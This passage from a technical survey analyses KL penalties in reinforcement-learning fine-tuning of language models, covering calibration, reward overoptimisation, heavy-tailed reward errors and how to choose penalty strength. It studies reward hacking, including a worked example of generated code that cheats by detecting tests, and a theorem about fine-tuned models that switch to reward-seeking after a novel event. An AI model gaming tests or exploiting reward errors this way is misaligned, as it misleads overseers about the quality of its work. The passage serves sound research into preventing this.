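These results suggest that the anchor is unnecessary for calibrating stated confidence when answers can be checked. The base model already stated far too much confidence, so even a penalty strong enough to keep the model from changing at all would have left an ECE of 0.40 on the other tasks. The experiment did not test whether adding a KL penalty to the new reward would help further.

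The new reward does not keep the other kinds of confidence calibrated. In Example E, its optimal policy always answers A while stating a confidence of 60%, so the token probability and the agreement among samples both rise to 100%, as they do with a reward for correctness alone. A user who relies on either measure still needs an anchor or a correction after training.

Details of the training algorithm can also make a model miscalibrated even when the reward is a proper scoring rule. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict the results of gene experiments, using the logarithmic score as the reward. Standard GRPO gave an ECE of 0.29, while GRPO without one normalisation step, PPO and another common algorithm all gave 0.04 or less. Every run used the same KL penalty ($\beta = 0.001$), so the penalty does not explain the difference.

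Normalisation divides each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Suppose an event happens 60% of the time and the sampled predictions cluster around 80%. The rewards vary about four times as much when the event doesn't happen as when it does, because the logarithmic score heavily penalises confident mistakes. This larger signal should pull the predictions back down. After the division, both outcomes have the same weight, so the more frequent one determines the direction of training and the predictions keep rising toward 100%. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) drops the normalisation for this reason. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also using the confidence that a model expresses during its reasoning.

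All of these rewards depend on knowing whether an answer was correct, which is rarely possible for open-ended writing. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* suggests using agreement among the model's own samples as a substitute. But reward training tends to inflate that agreement, so a developer would have to measure it on a model that such training has not made overconfident.

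## Effects on reward hacking

A KL penalty and early stopping both limit reward hacking by keeping the policy near the reference. The penalty improves on early stopping only if it produces better answers at the same distance from the reference.

### How gold reward rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured reward hacking with a simulated rater because human labels were too expensive. The rater was a reward model with 6 billion parameters, and its scores served as the gold reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on most of these labels. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. They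 scored the results with both the proxy and the gold reward model.

Let $d$ be the square root of KL(policy || reference), and set the reference's gold reward to zero. The gold reward closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants fitted separately for each method and proxy. Both curves rise and then fall. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and returns to zero at $d = e^{a/b}$, where the KL divergence is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times its value at the peak. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, for example, gold reward peaks at 1.8 after 20 nats and is back to zero after 148.

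Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error, so the formulas describe the curves without explaining them. They chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, or about 6 nats, but it also correctly predicted gold rewards up to $n = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold near the start, where its slope is infinite.

Better proxies delayed the decline. For reinforcement learning, $b$ fell steadily as the proxy grew, while $a$ hardly changed. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Increasing the policy's size made less difference. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

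### The same curve with and without the penalty

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty with a policy and proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. Penalised runs settled at a smaller divergence from the initial policy, but an unpenalised run had the same gold reward when it passed through that divergence. They therefore compare the penalty to early stopping.

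The penalty raised the proxy reward at any given divergence and so widened the gap between proxy and gold reward.

The formula for the tilted policy suggests why. Among all policies with a given KL divergence, the tilted policy has the highest expected proxy reward, since any policy that beat it would also score higher on the penalised objective. The idealised unpenalised updates described earlier pass through these same tilted policies, so adding a penalty to them would be equivalent to stopping early. PPO, however, makes some changes that increase the divergence without raising either the proxy or the gold reward. A penalty discourages such changes, so the policy gains more proxy reward per nat of divergence. In this experiment, the extra proxy reward brought no measurable increase in gold reward.

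This result counts against the idea that the penalty filters noise out of the policy, because filtering should have raised gold reward at equal divergence. But it comes from one environment with mostly default PPO settings, and Gao and colleagues warn that it may be sensitive to those settings. They also couldn't explain why PPO's own limit on each update seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty.

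Early stopping also requires knowing when to stop. A developer who can't measure gold reward during training may still prefer a penalty that makes the run converge on its own, although choosing $\beta$ is difficult for the same reason.

### Random noise does not explain the decline

Suppose the proxy is the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. If gold reward has variance $v$ and the noise has variance $s^2$, a response whose proxy reward is $x$ above average has an expected gold reward only

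$$\frac{v}{v + s^2}\,x$$

above average. This is the empirical Bayes shrinkage formula from the baseball example. Gao and colleagues call the shortfall regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Because the noise is independent of the gold reward, the tilting factor $e^{(\text{gold} + \text{noise})/\beta}$ splits into a gold part and a noise part, and the policy tilts toward gold reward as if there were no noise. With $v = s^2 = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the proxy reward rises by 4 and the gold reward by 2. A noiseless proxy would also raise gold reward by 2, but with a divergence of 2 nats instead of 4. The noisy proxy overestimates the improvement, but gold reward keeps rising as the policy moves further from the pretrained distribution.

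Independent normal noise therefore cannot produce the decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Any method that limits the distance from the reference limits the damage from this kind of systematic error.

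Training a new proxy on the current policy's responses addresses this error more directly. If a run covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new proxy for each, adding up the gains from the fitted formula gives

$$R = d\,(a - b\log d + b \log k).$$

In the earlier example, using four proxies instead of one would raise the gold reward at 20 nats from 1.8 to 4.3. This assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same from stage to stage and that distances add across stages. Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption.

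### Overoptimisation without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it shows the same pattern. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of $\beta$ for each. SLiC is a related loss that stops pushing two responses apart once the gap between them is large enough. As a stand-in for gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset.

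For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as a weaker pull towards the reference let the policy move further from it. With a weak pull, the win rate often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately. IPO kept the policy closer to the reference at the same settings, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no decline in win rate. The reference in the loss made a difference here by affecting how far the policy moved.

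The formula from Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in the square root of KL did about as well, so the experiment supports the shape of the curve more than the exact formula. Each win rate came from only 256 prompts, so its standard error is up to 3 percentage points.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to responses absent from the dataset. Suppose a prompt has three responses, A, B and C, all equally likely under the reference, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. The DPO loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally likely. A policy can therefore minimize it by giving A and B a probability of 0.5 each, or by giving them 0.0005 each and putting the remaining 0.999 on C, which nobody rated. In a small simulated task with a single recorded preference, training with each of the three losses moved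 substantial probability onto sequences outside the data.

The training statistics were poor predictors of overoptimisation. For DPO and SLiC, a model's accuracy at ranking pairs of responses had almost no relation to its win rate. For IPO, the relation disappeared among models of the same size. Correcting for length, one of the best-known features that such models exploit, did not remove the overoptimisation.

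### Rare errors with very large rewards

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that what a KL penalty can guarantee when the reward contains errors depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than $e^{-\lambda t}$ for every $\lambda > 0$. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, policies exist with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference.

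The proof constructs such a policy. Let $p_t$ be the reference's probability of producing a response with a proxy reward above $t$. The new policy raises this probability to $c/t$ for some constant $c$ and leaves the relative probabilities within each group unchanged. The average proxy reward then rises by about $c$ or more, because a fraction $c/t$ of the responses each earn more than $t$. For large $t$, the divergence is at most about

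$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{p_t}.$$

With a heavy tail, $\log(1/p_t)$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence shrinks to zero. The next table compares two tails for $c = 10$.

| Threshold $t$ | New probability above $t$ | KL if $p_t = t^{-3}$ (heavy) | KL if $p_t = e^{-t}$ (light) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 10.0 |

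With the heavy tail, a policy can gain at least 10 units of proxy reward while diverging from the reference by 0.002 nats, by exploiting an error in one of every 10,000 responses. If true reward is light-tailed, such a small divergence can hardly change its average, so the policy is no better than the reference. The heavy tail also means that the tilted policy doesn't exist, because the sum that normalises its probabilities is infinite for every $\beta$.

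If the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, lowering $\beta$ raises the average true reward without limit. The example with normal noise is a special case.

To see which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts generated by a Llama chat model were roughly normal, as were the smaller model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens. The larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for sequences that would maximize the larger model's score. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary text, and had a log probability of −1,340. Producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

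Catastrophic exploitation of this kind therefore looks unlikely for those two models. But the search covered a tiny part of all possible sequences, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are also light-tailed. A bounded reward rules the problem out, although clipping a reward can create new errors. For example, a trading agent with clipped profits would ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one.

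Light tails don't explain why gold reward fell in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. Kwa and colleagues think the errors there depended on the true reward. An example adapted from theirs shows that optimizing the proxy can fail even when its errors average zero at every level of quality. Suppose true reward is standard normal, and the proxy has errors, with a standard deviation of 2, only on responses whose true reward is between −1 and 1. Nearly all extremely high proxy scores then belong to these mediocre responses, so selecting for such scores cannot push true reward above 1. If large errors are most common among bad responses, true reward can fall.

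The theorem for heavy tails proves that bad policies exist, but it doesn't prove that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues expect reward hacking to be a greater danger when a trainer holds the divergence at a fixed value, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Once a policy produces a rare response with an enormous reward, making that exploit more extreme can raise the reward more than using the allowed divergence to produce better answers.

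### A reference that only imitates trusted behaviour

The penalty also relies on the reference model being safe. A pretrained model imitates people, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can stay close to an imitator without staying close to the people it imitates. Suppose a trusted person never takes some harmful action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1% because it can't rule the action out. KL(person || imitator) is only 0.01. A policy identical to the imitator has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person.

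Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that averages over all computable models of the person, giving shorter programs more weight. For each program that fits the person's past behaviour, a slightly longer one fits it equally well by behaving identically until some new event occurs and then pursuing reward. If the extra code takes 20 bits, the longer program has at least $2^{-20}$ of the shorter one's weight, so a fine-tuned model that switches to reward-seeking after the event has a KL divergence of at most about 14 nats from the imitator. This bound doesn't grow with the length of the task. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

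Cohen and colleagues then looked for similar behaviour in a real model. An agent built on the Mixtral base model played a teacher, and the same base model played the student and served as the reference. The agent's reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies. A fixed penalty per token was hard to tune because it either stopped the agent from learning or became negligible once the agent found a high-reward strategy. They therefore built a network that could not exceed a total budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

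The agents learned to say nothing. The student then often said nothing too, and the sentiment classifier gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the agents' divergence from the base model came at the start, since silence is easy to predict after a few silent turns. GPT-3.5 preferred the base model to the agents with 10 nats of divergence in 85% of comparisons, and to those with 20 nats in 89%.

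A budget of 10 nats is roughly enough to turn behaviour that occurs in one of 22,000 conversations into behaviour that occurs in all of them. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student, so the agents were probably further from human behaviour than from the pretrained model. The sentiment reward was deliberately poor, and the experiment did not test the theorem's claim about reward-seeking programs. It does show that a total budget that looks small per token can still allow a complete change of behaviour. When Cohen and colleagues made conversations longer without raising the budget, empty turns were about as frequent with 10 nats and more frequent with 20.

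They don't conclude that another divergence would necessarily be safer. Total variation distance measures the probability moved from some outcomes to others, and a policy optimised under a limit on it raises the probability only of actions that maximise the faulty reward, even if the reference is a perfect copy of the person. They propose changing the reference instead, to an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it, and asks for help when too little probability remains. With high probability, a policy within a given KL budget of this imitator is also within that budget of the person. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a language model.

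### Penalties based on the quality of the proxy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a penalty from how well the proxy works under the reference policy. They define a proxy as a reward that has a positive correlation $q$ with the true reward under that policy, and hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that leaves true reward below the reference policy's. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as cars drive roughly as people do.

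Their guarantee follows from a short calculation. Let $P$ and $T$ be the proxy and true rewards, measured in standard deviations from their averages under the reference. Then

$$P = q\,T + \sqrt{1 - q^2}\,N,$$

where $N$ has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference and is uncorrelated with $T$. Under a new policy $\pi$, the average of $N$ can be at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence from the reference, or $C(\pi) - 1$ in the earlier notation. Therefore

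$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[T] \geq \frac{1}{q}\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[P] - \sqrt{1 - q^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}\right).$$

If the right-hand side is positive, the policy is better than the reference. With $\chi^2 = 4$, the proxy reward has to rise by more than 0.87 standard deviations to guarantee an improvement when $q = 0.9$, and by more than 1.73 when $q = 0.5$. In the proxy's original units, the penalty strength is the proxy's standard deviation times $\sqrt{1-q^2}$. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also reports this result.

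This rule is closer to statistical shrinkage than a fixed $\beta$ is, because it pulls the model harder toward the reference when the proxy is noisier. However, a developer needs some true rewards to estimate $q$, and the rare responses that training will exploit may barely affect the correlation under the reference. The chi-squared divergence guards against that risk, as it does in χPO.

Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to occupancy measures, which describe how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. The usual penalty compares only which actions the policies choose in each state. An agent can sometimes reach a very unfamiliar state through a few slightly unusual actions, and comparing occupancy measures detects this. Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and RLHF, using a separate network to estimate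 the divergence between occupancy measures.

Occupancy penalties led to higher true reward than action penalties in all the environments. In some, it was hard to find any action penalty that both prevented hacking and allowed a meaningful improvement over the reference policy. The chi-squared version was less sensitive to the penalty strength than KL and often achieved higher true reward. These results suggest that the choice of divergence can change how much true quality a policy gains, whereas Gao and colleagues found that varying the strength of a KL penalty did not.

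### Repairing the reward instead

Wang and colleagues, whose robust-regret method came up earlier, argue that a KL penalty can't fix a faulty reward. It only shrinks the set of policies over which training maximises that reward. For any $\lambda > 0$, they bound the average size of the reward error by

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi|e| \leq \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\lambda |e|}\big]\Big).$$

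A smaller divergence tightens the bound, but the last term does not depend on the penalty's strength. If the errors are heavy-tailed, that term is infinite and the bound is useless, which agrees with the result of Kwa and colleagues.

The method chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest across all reward functions within some distance of the proxy. A policy's regret is how far it falls short of the best policy for a given reward function. In the three-response example from the opening section, with rewards of 0, 1 and 3, the chosen policy always gives response C if the proxy's errors add up to at most 2. If they may add up to 5, it gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.07, 0.27 and 0.67. This calculation doesn't use the reference's probabilities, but in training the allowance for error grows with the KL divergence from the reference, which serves as a measure of distrust in the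 proxy.

Wang and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters against a small reward model and used a larger one as the gold standard. None of the runs had a KL penalty. The table gives each method's highest average gold reward over five repetitions, relative to the starting model.

| Method | Highest gold reward | Proxy reward at that point | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
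| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| Average of several reward models | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33 |
| Protection against the worst-case reward | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |
| Protection against the worst-case regret | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |

The other methods never reached 1.43 at any divergence, so changing the reward raised the curve rather than just stopping at a better point on it. Pessimism alone was not enough, since protecting against the worst-case reward gave the lowest peak. But Wang and colleagues used the gold model to choose the settings and the initial allowance for error, which a developer without a trustworthy gold model could not do. The experiment also doesn't show how a well-tuned KL penalty would have compared.

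### When removing the penalty does harm

With learned rewards, removing the penalty did no harm at equal divergence in the experiment by Gao and colleagues, or in the short runs by Sun and colleagues. It did clear harm in the experiments of Ziegler and colleagues and of Çağatan and Akgün. These results are compatible if the penalty mainly limits how far the policy moves, because removing it would then be harmless when something else stops the policy before gold reward starts to fall.

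When a program checks the answers, gold reward may never start to fall. This is consistent with the success of the recipes described earlier that train reasoning models without a penalty. But accuracy and reward don't measure how often a model exploits a flawed test, so the recipes' success is weak evidence about whether a penalty would reduce such exploits.

**Example F.** A program gives a reward of 1 to any code that passes its tests, including code that cheats by detecting the tests. On an easy task, the reference model writes correct code 30% of the time and cheats 0.3% of the time. On a hard task, it writes correct code 0.1% of the time and cheats 1% of the time. Its other attempts fail.

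| Policy | Easy: correct | Easy: cheats | Hard: correct | Hard: cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.300 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| Tilted, β = 1 | 0.536 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.027 |
| Tilted, β = 0.2 | 0.975 | 0.010 | 0.057 | 0.566 |
| Tilted, β → 0 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.091 | 0.909 |

Correct code and cheating earn the same reward, so the penalty affects how often the policy passes the tests but not the ratio of correct code to cheating. If cheating is no worse than failing, weakening the penalty improves the policy on both tasks. If cheating is as bad as correct code is good, perhaps because a user will rely on the code, the average value on the hard task falls from −0.01 under the reference to −0.82 as $\beta$ approaches zero. A penalty strong enough to prevent this fall would also prevent much of the improvement on the easy task, whereas a test that catches the cheating would avoid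 the loss on both tasks.

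## Choosing how hard to pull and toward what

In Example F, no single penalty strength suited both the easy and the hard task. In shrinkage theory, the best strength depends on how noisy the raw estimate is and how far the target is from the truth. In fine-tuning, practitioners often choose both the strength and the target by convention.

### Fixed strengths and divergence budgets

*PrAg-PO* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of mathematical reasoning, set $\beta$ to 0.001 in its baseline to match the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It also tried 0.04, the value that a popular training library originally used. The second value is 40 times the first, and neither depends on the amount of data or the noise in the reward.

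The main alternative is a controller like the one Ziegler and colleagues used in 2019. With a budget of $K$ nats, it updated $\beta$ after each batch by the rule

$$\beta_{\text{new}} = \beta\,(1 + 0.1\,e), \qquad e = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL} - K}{K},\ -0.2,\ 0.2\right),$$

where the clip keeps $e$ between −0.2 and 0.2. With a budget of 10 nats, any divergence of 12 nats or more raises $\beta$ by 2%, so doubling it takes 35 updates. The controller also makes the scale of the reward irrelevant. If someone multiplies every reward by ten, $\beta$ ends up ten times larger and the policy is the same.

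As the measurements get farther from the target, a fixed budget pulls the estimate harder toward it, while James–Stein pulls less. With ten unknowns and unit noise, if the squared distance $S$ from the target to the measurements rises from 20 to 100, James–Stein lowers the pull $c$ from 0.40 to 0.08, because a large distance suggests that the target is poor. A rule that always stops at a squared distance of 5 from the target raises $c$ from 0.50 to 0.78. A well-chosen budget can still work well, but the advice that it should grow like $\log M$ gives only its growth rate, not its size.

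### Choosing the strength from data

Li and Ignatiadis (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, use data to choose how strongly to shrink in a problem with a similar structure. For example, astronomers might want to estimate the fraction of spiral galaxies in each of many regions of the sky. They have a few human-labelled images per region, many unlabelled ones, and a classifier that can make a prediction for every image.

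The first step works within each region. Let $\bar Y$ be the average human label, $\bar Z$ the average prediction on the same images, and $\tilde Z$ the average prediction on the unlabelled images. The estimate

$$\bar Y + \lambda\,(\tilde Z - \bar Z)$$

is unbiased for every $\lambda$, however bad the classifier is, because the two averages of predictions have the same expected value. The method picks the $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 that gives the smallest variance.

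The second step pulls this estimate toward $\tilde Z$, which may be biased but has little noise. To see how data can set the amount, write $x_j$ for the first-step estimate in region $j$, $s_j^2$ for its variance and $t_j$ for the target, and treat the target as fixed. The average of $(x_j - t_j)^2$ is the target's squared error plus $s_j^2$. Therefore

$$\sum_j \big[(1-2c)\,s_j^2 + c^2 (x_j - t_j)^2\big]$$

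is an unbiased estimate of the total risk for any fixed $c$, and it involves no unknown true values. It is smallest at $c = \sum_j s_j^2 / \sum_j (x_j - t_j)^2$, which is almost the James–Stein formula. If the variance is 0.01 in every region and the average squared gap is 0.04, $c$ is 0.25. With a better classifier and an average gap of 0.0125, it is 0.8.

The full method needs a correction because $\tilde Z$ appears in both the estimate and the target. Li and Ignatiadis prove that their way of choosing the amount of shrinkage is asymptotically optimal. In their experiments, the method adapted to how reliable the predictions were.

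There is no comparable standard rule for choosing $\beta$. The astronomers have human labels in every region, which give an unbiased estimate of each true fraction. In RLHF, the counterpart would be the gold reward of the fine-tuned policy's responses, which developers rarely observe. The proxy reward cannot replace it, because the tilted policy's average proxy reward never falls as $\beta$ gets smaller.

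One could reweight gold ratings of responses from the reference to imitate each tilted policy, but this would reduce the effective sample size from $n$ to about $n/C(\pi)$, where $C(\pi)$ is the coverage coefficient. Because $C(\pi)$ is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, 22,000 ratings would give an effective sample size of at most one at 10 nats.

Rating new responses from each candidate policy avoids this problem, and the first step of the galaxy method could reduce the number of ratings needed. Suppose the proxy scores a very large number of responses and people rate some of them. If the proxy's correlation with gold reward is 0.8, 360 ratings give the same precision as 1,000 would without the proxy. If reward hacking has reduced the correlation to 0.2, the developer needs 960, so the proxy saves few ratings for the policies that most need checking. This procedure would be a form of cross-validation,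 and the decoding-time mixtures described earlier could supply the candidates from a single training run.

Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, do set the strength from data, though for a different purpose. They want to maximise pass@k minus the usual KL penalty. They prove that the optimum for each prompt is an ordinary tilted policy with strength

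$$\beta_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\beta}{k\,(1-p^*)^{k-1}},$$

where $p^*$ is that policy's success rate on the prompt. One can compute $p^*$ before training from the reference's success rate, estimated from a fixed set of samples.

For $\beta = 0.5$, the rule has the following effect.

| Reference success rate | Optimal success rate, $k=1$ | Optimal success rate, $k=4$ | $\beta_{\text{eff}}$, $k=4$ |
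|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 40% | 0.56 |
| 80% | 97% | 81% | 18 |

The easy prompt hardly changes, since four attempts almost always include a success. Matrenok and colleagues trained models with 4 and 7 billion parameters and tested them on a 2026 mathematics competition. Training with $k$ above 1 usually improved single-attempt results less but did better when the model had many attempts. The rule adapts to a prompt's difficulty but not to the noise in its reward, so it is not a shrinkage rule.

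### Penalty strength in reasoning training

Lu and colleagues found that, in long runs, $\beta = 0.04$ delayed the collapse in accuracy that often ends GRPO training. They also report substantially lower accuracy than with their own method, but that method has no KL penalty and also mixes many prompt templates, so the difference is not due to $\beta$ alone.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, varied $\beta$ from 0.05 to 1 while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics. They tried several ways of applying the penalty, two of which gave stable training. With both, smaller values of $\beta$ gave higher accuracy.

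The penalty was more useful when training lagged behind generation. Large training systems often generate responses with a policy that is several updates old. With lags of 5 to 20 updates, a penalty with $\beta = 0.005$ stabilised runs that were unstable without one.

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares GRPO with and without a penalty on three Qwen3 base models. The table gives pass@16 on MATH500 and on the 2025 AIME, a competition with harder problems.

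| Model size | MATH500, no penalty | MATH500, penalty | AIME, no penalty | AIME, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 78.6% | 77.1% | 16.8% | 18.3% |
| 4 billion | 86.2% | 91.1% | 34.2% | 50.9% |
| 30 billion | 91.6% | 90.2% | 27.5% | 22.0% |

The penalty helped the middle-sized model a lot, made little difference to the smallest, and slightly hurt the largest. Some of this pattern may be chance, because the reported standard deviations, up to 3.7 points, come from resampling answers, not from repeating the training. A program that checks final answers adds little noise to the reward, so any benefit from the penalty probably came from steadying the optimisation.

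### Base models, supervised models and combinations

The reference is usually the model that reinforcement learning starts from, but it could be an earlier one. In the experiments on diversity, supervised fine-tuning removed much of the base model's variety, which is a reason to pull toward the base model. However, the base model may lack behaviour that the supervised stage added on purpose.

Suppose the supervised model answers a question directly 90% of the time, while the base model does so 1% of the time and otherwise continues with more questions. Changing the reference from the supervised model to the base model lowers the log-odds of a direct answer by 6.8. To compensate, the reward for answering directly would have to rise by $6.8\beta$, which is trivial at $\beta = 0.001$ and large at $\beta = 1$. Under a budget of 10 nats of KL divergence from the base model, the supervised model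 would have used 3.8 before reinforcement learning began.

A developer can also penalise divergence from several references. With weights $w_i$ that sum to one,

$$\sum_i w_i\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_i) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \bar\pi) + \text{constant}, \qquad \bar\pi(y) \propto \prod_i \pi_i(y)^{w_i}.$$

The penalty is therefore the same as one toward a single reference that averages the log probabilities. With equal weights in this example, the combined reference answers directly 23% of the time, whereas averaging the probabilities would give 45.5%. If any one reference gives a response zero probability, the combined reference does too. Averaging the divergences in the other direction, KL(reference || policy), is equivalent to using the ordinary average of the probabilities. The theory of multiple references mentioned earlier gives learning rates for this setting, but choosing good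 weights, like choosing $\beta$, requires gold reward.

### An overconfident reference

A reference can be harmful if it is very confident where it has little data. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied this problem in simulated robots. They trained a network to imitate expert demonstrations and used it as the reference for reinforcement learning. In each situation, the network outputs a normal distribution over actions with mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$. If the policy's distribution has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

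$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{reference}) = \log\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu - \mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2} - \frac12.$$

With $\sigma = 1$ and means 1 apart, the divergence is 0.5 for $\sigma_0 = 1$, about 97 for $\sigma_0 = 0.1$, and almost 10,000 for $\sigma_0 = 0.01$. The gradient that pulls an action $a$ toward the reference is proportional to $(a - \mu_0)/\sigma_0^2$, so it grows just as fast.

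Rudner and colleagues found that the imitation network's standard deviation, $\sigma_0$, fell almost to zero in situations unlike the demonstrations. For a policy with a fixed standard deviation, the penalty on the mean is a ridge penalty with strength $\beta/\sigma_0^2$, so the pull toward the imitation network's mean, $\mu_0$, is strongest in unfamiliar situations, where $\mu_0$ is least reliable. This made training slow and unstable and produced worse policies.

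Putting a lower limit on $\sigma_0$ keeps the numbers finite but still pulls the policy toward poor actions. Their remedy was to use a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data, as the reference. The resulting policies significantly outperformed existing methods on walking and hand-manipulation tasks.

For language models the problem is milder, because the penalty depends on the logarithm of a token's probability. If an overconfident reference assigns a good token a probability of one in a billion, always choosing that token adds 21 nats to the penalty, which is still twice the 10-nat limit for a whole response.

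### References that change during training

Some developers periodically replace the reference with the current policy. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ProRL, a 2025 recipe for long training runs, used such resets to overcome the performance loss from the KL penalty. ProRL kept the penalty to prevent overfitting and keep long runs stable. Shah and colleagues also cite earlier work in which regular resets closed the gap between penalised and unpenalised training.

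Resetting the reference model to the current policy weakens the pull toward the original model. If training reaches the optimum before each reset, $k$ stages with strength $\beta$ end at the same tilted policy as one stage with strength $\beta/k$, as with the idealised clipped updates. If the reward is mistaken, resets help the policy exploit its errors, so their success with reliable checkers is weak evidence for using them with a learned reward.

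Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, keep the original model as the reference but have it rewrite the policy's response with as few corrections as possible. The policy then trains on the corrected version if that version earns a higher reward. The reference barely changes a good response, so the pull is strong only when the response is bad.

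When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on dialogue and programming, its reward levelled off early under a standard KL penalty, rose and then collapsed without any constraint, and kept rising with the corrections. On four Python benchmarks, a smaller model trained with corrections scored on average 30.8% higher, in relative terms, than one trained with DAPO. The standard DAPO recipe has no KL penalty, so this result doesn't show how corrections compare with one. The filter also relies on the reward used in training, so if that reward is faulty, the filter would discard genuine corrections and keep those that exploit the reward.

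### Penalties only among correct answers

When a checker labels responses right or wrong, the ordinary penalty discourages two different changes. Let $\rho$ be the policy's accuracy, and let $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ be its distributions over correct and incorrect responses. The divergence from the reference splits into

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{accuracies}) + \rho\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi^+ \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}^+) + (1-\rho)\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi^- \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}^-),$$

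where the first term compares the two models' chances of being right. In Example D, a policy that gives only the rarer correct response has a divergence of 3.0 nats, of which 1.4 come from being right more often and 1.6 from dropping the other correct response.

*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) penalises only $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^+ \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}^+)$. At any positive penalty strength, the ideal policy in Example D is always right and keeps the 4:1 ratio. With an ordinary penalty, the ideal policy approaches this one only as $\beta$ falls to zero.

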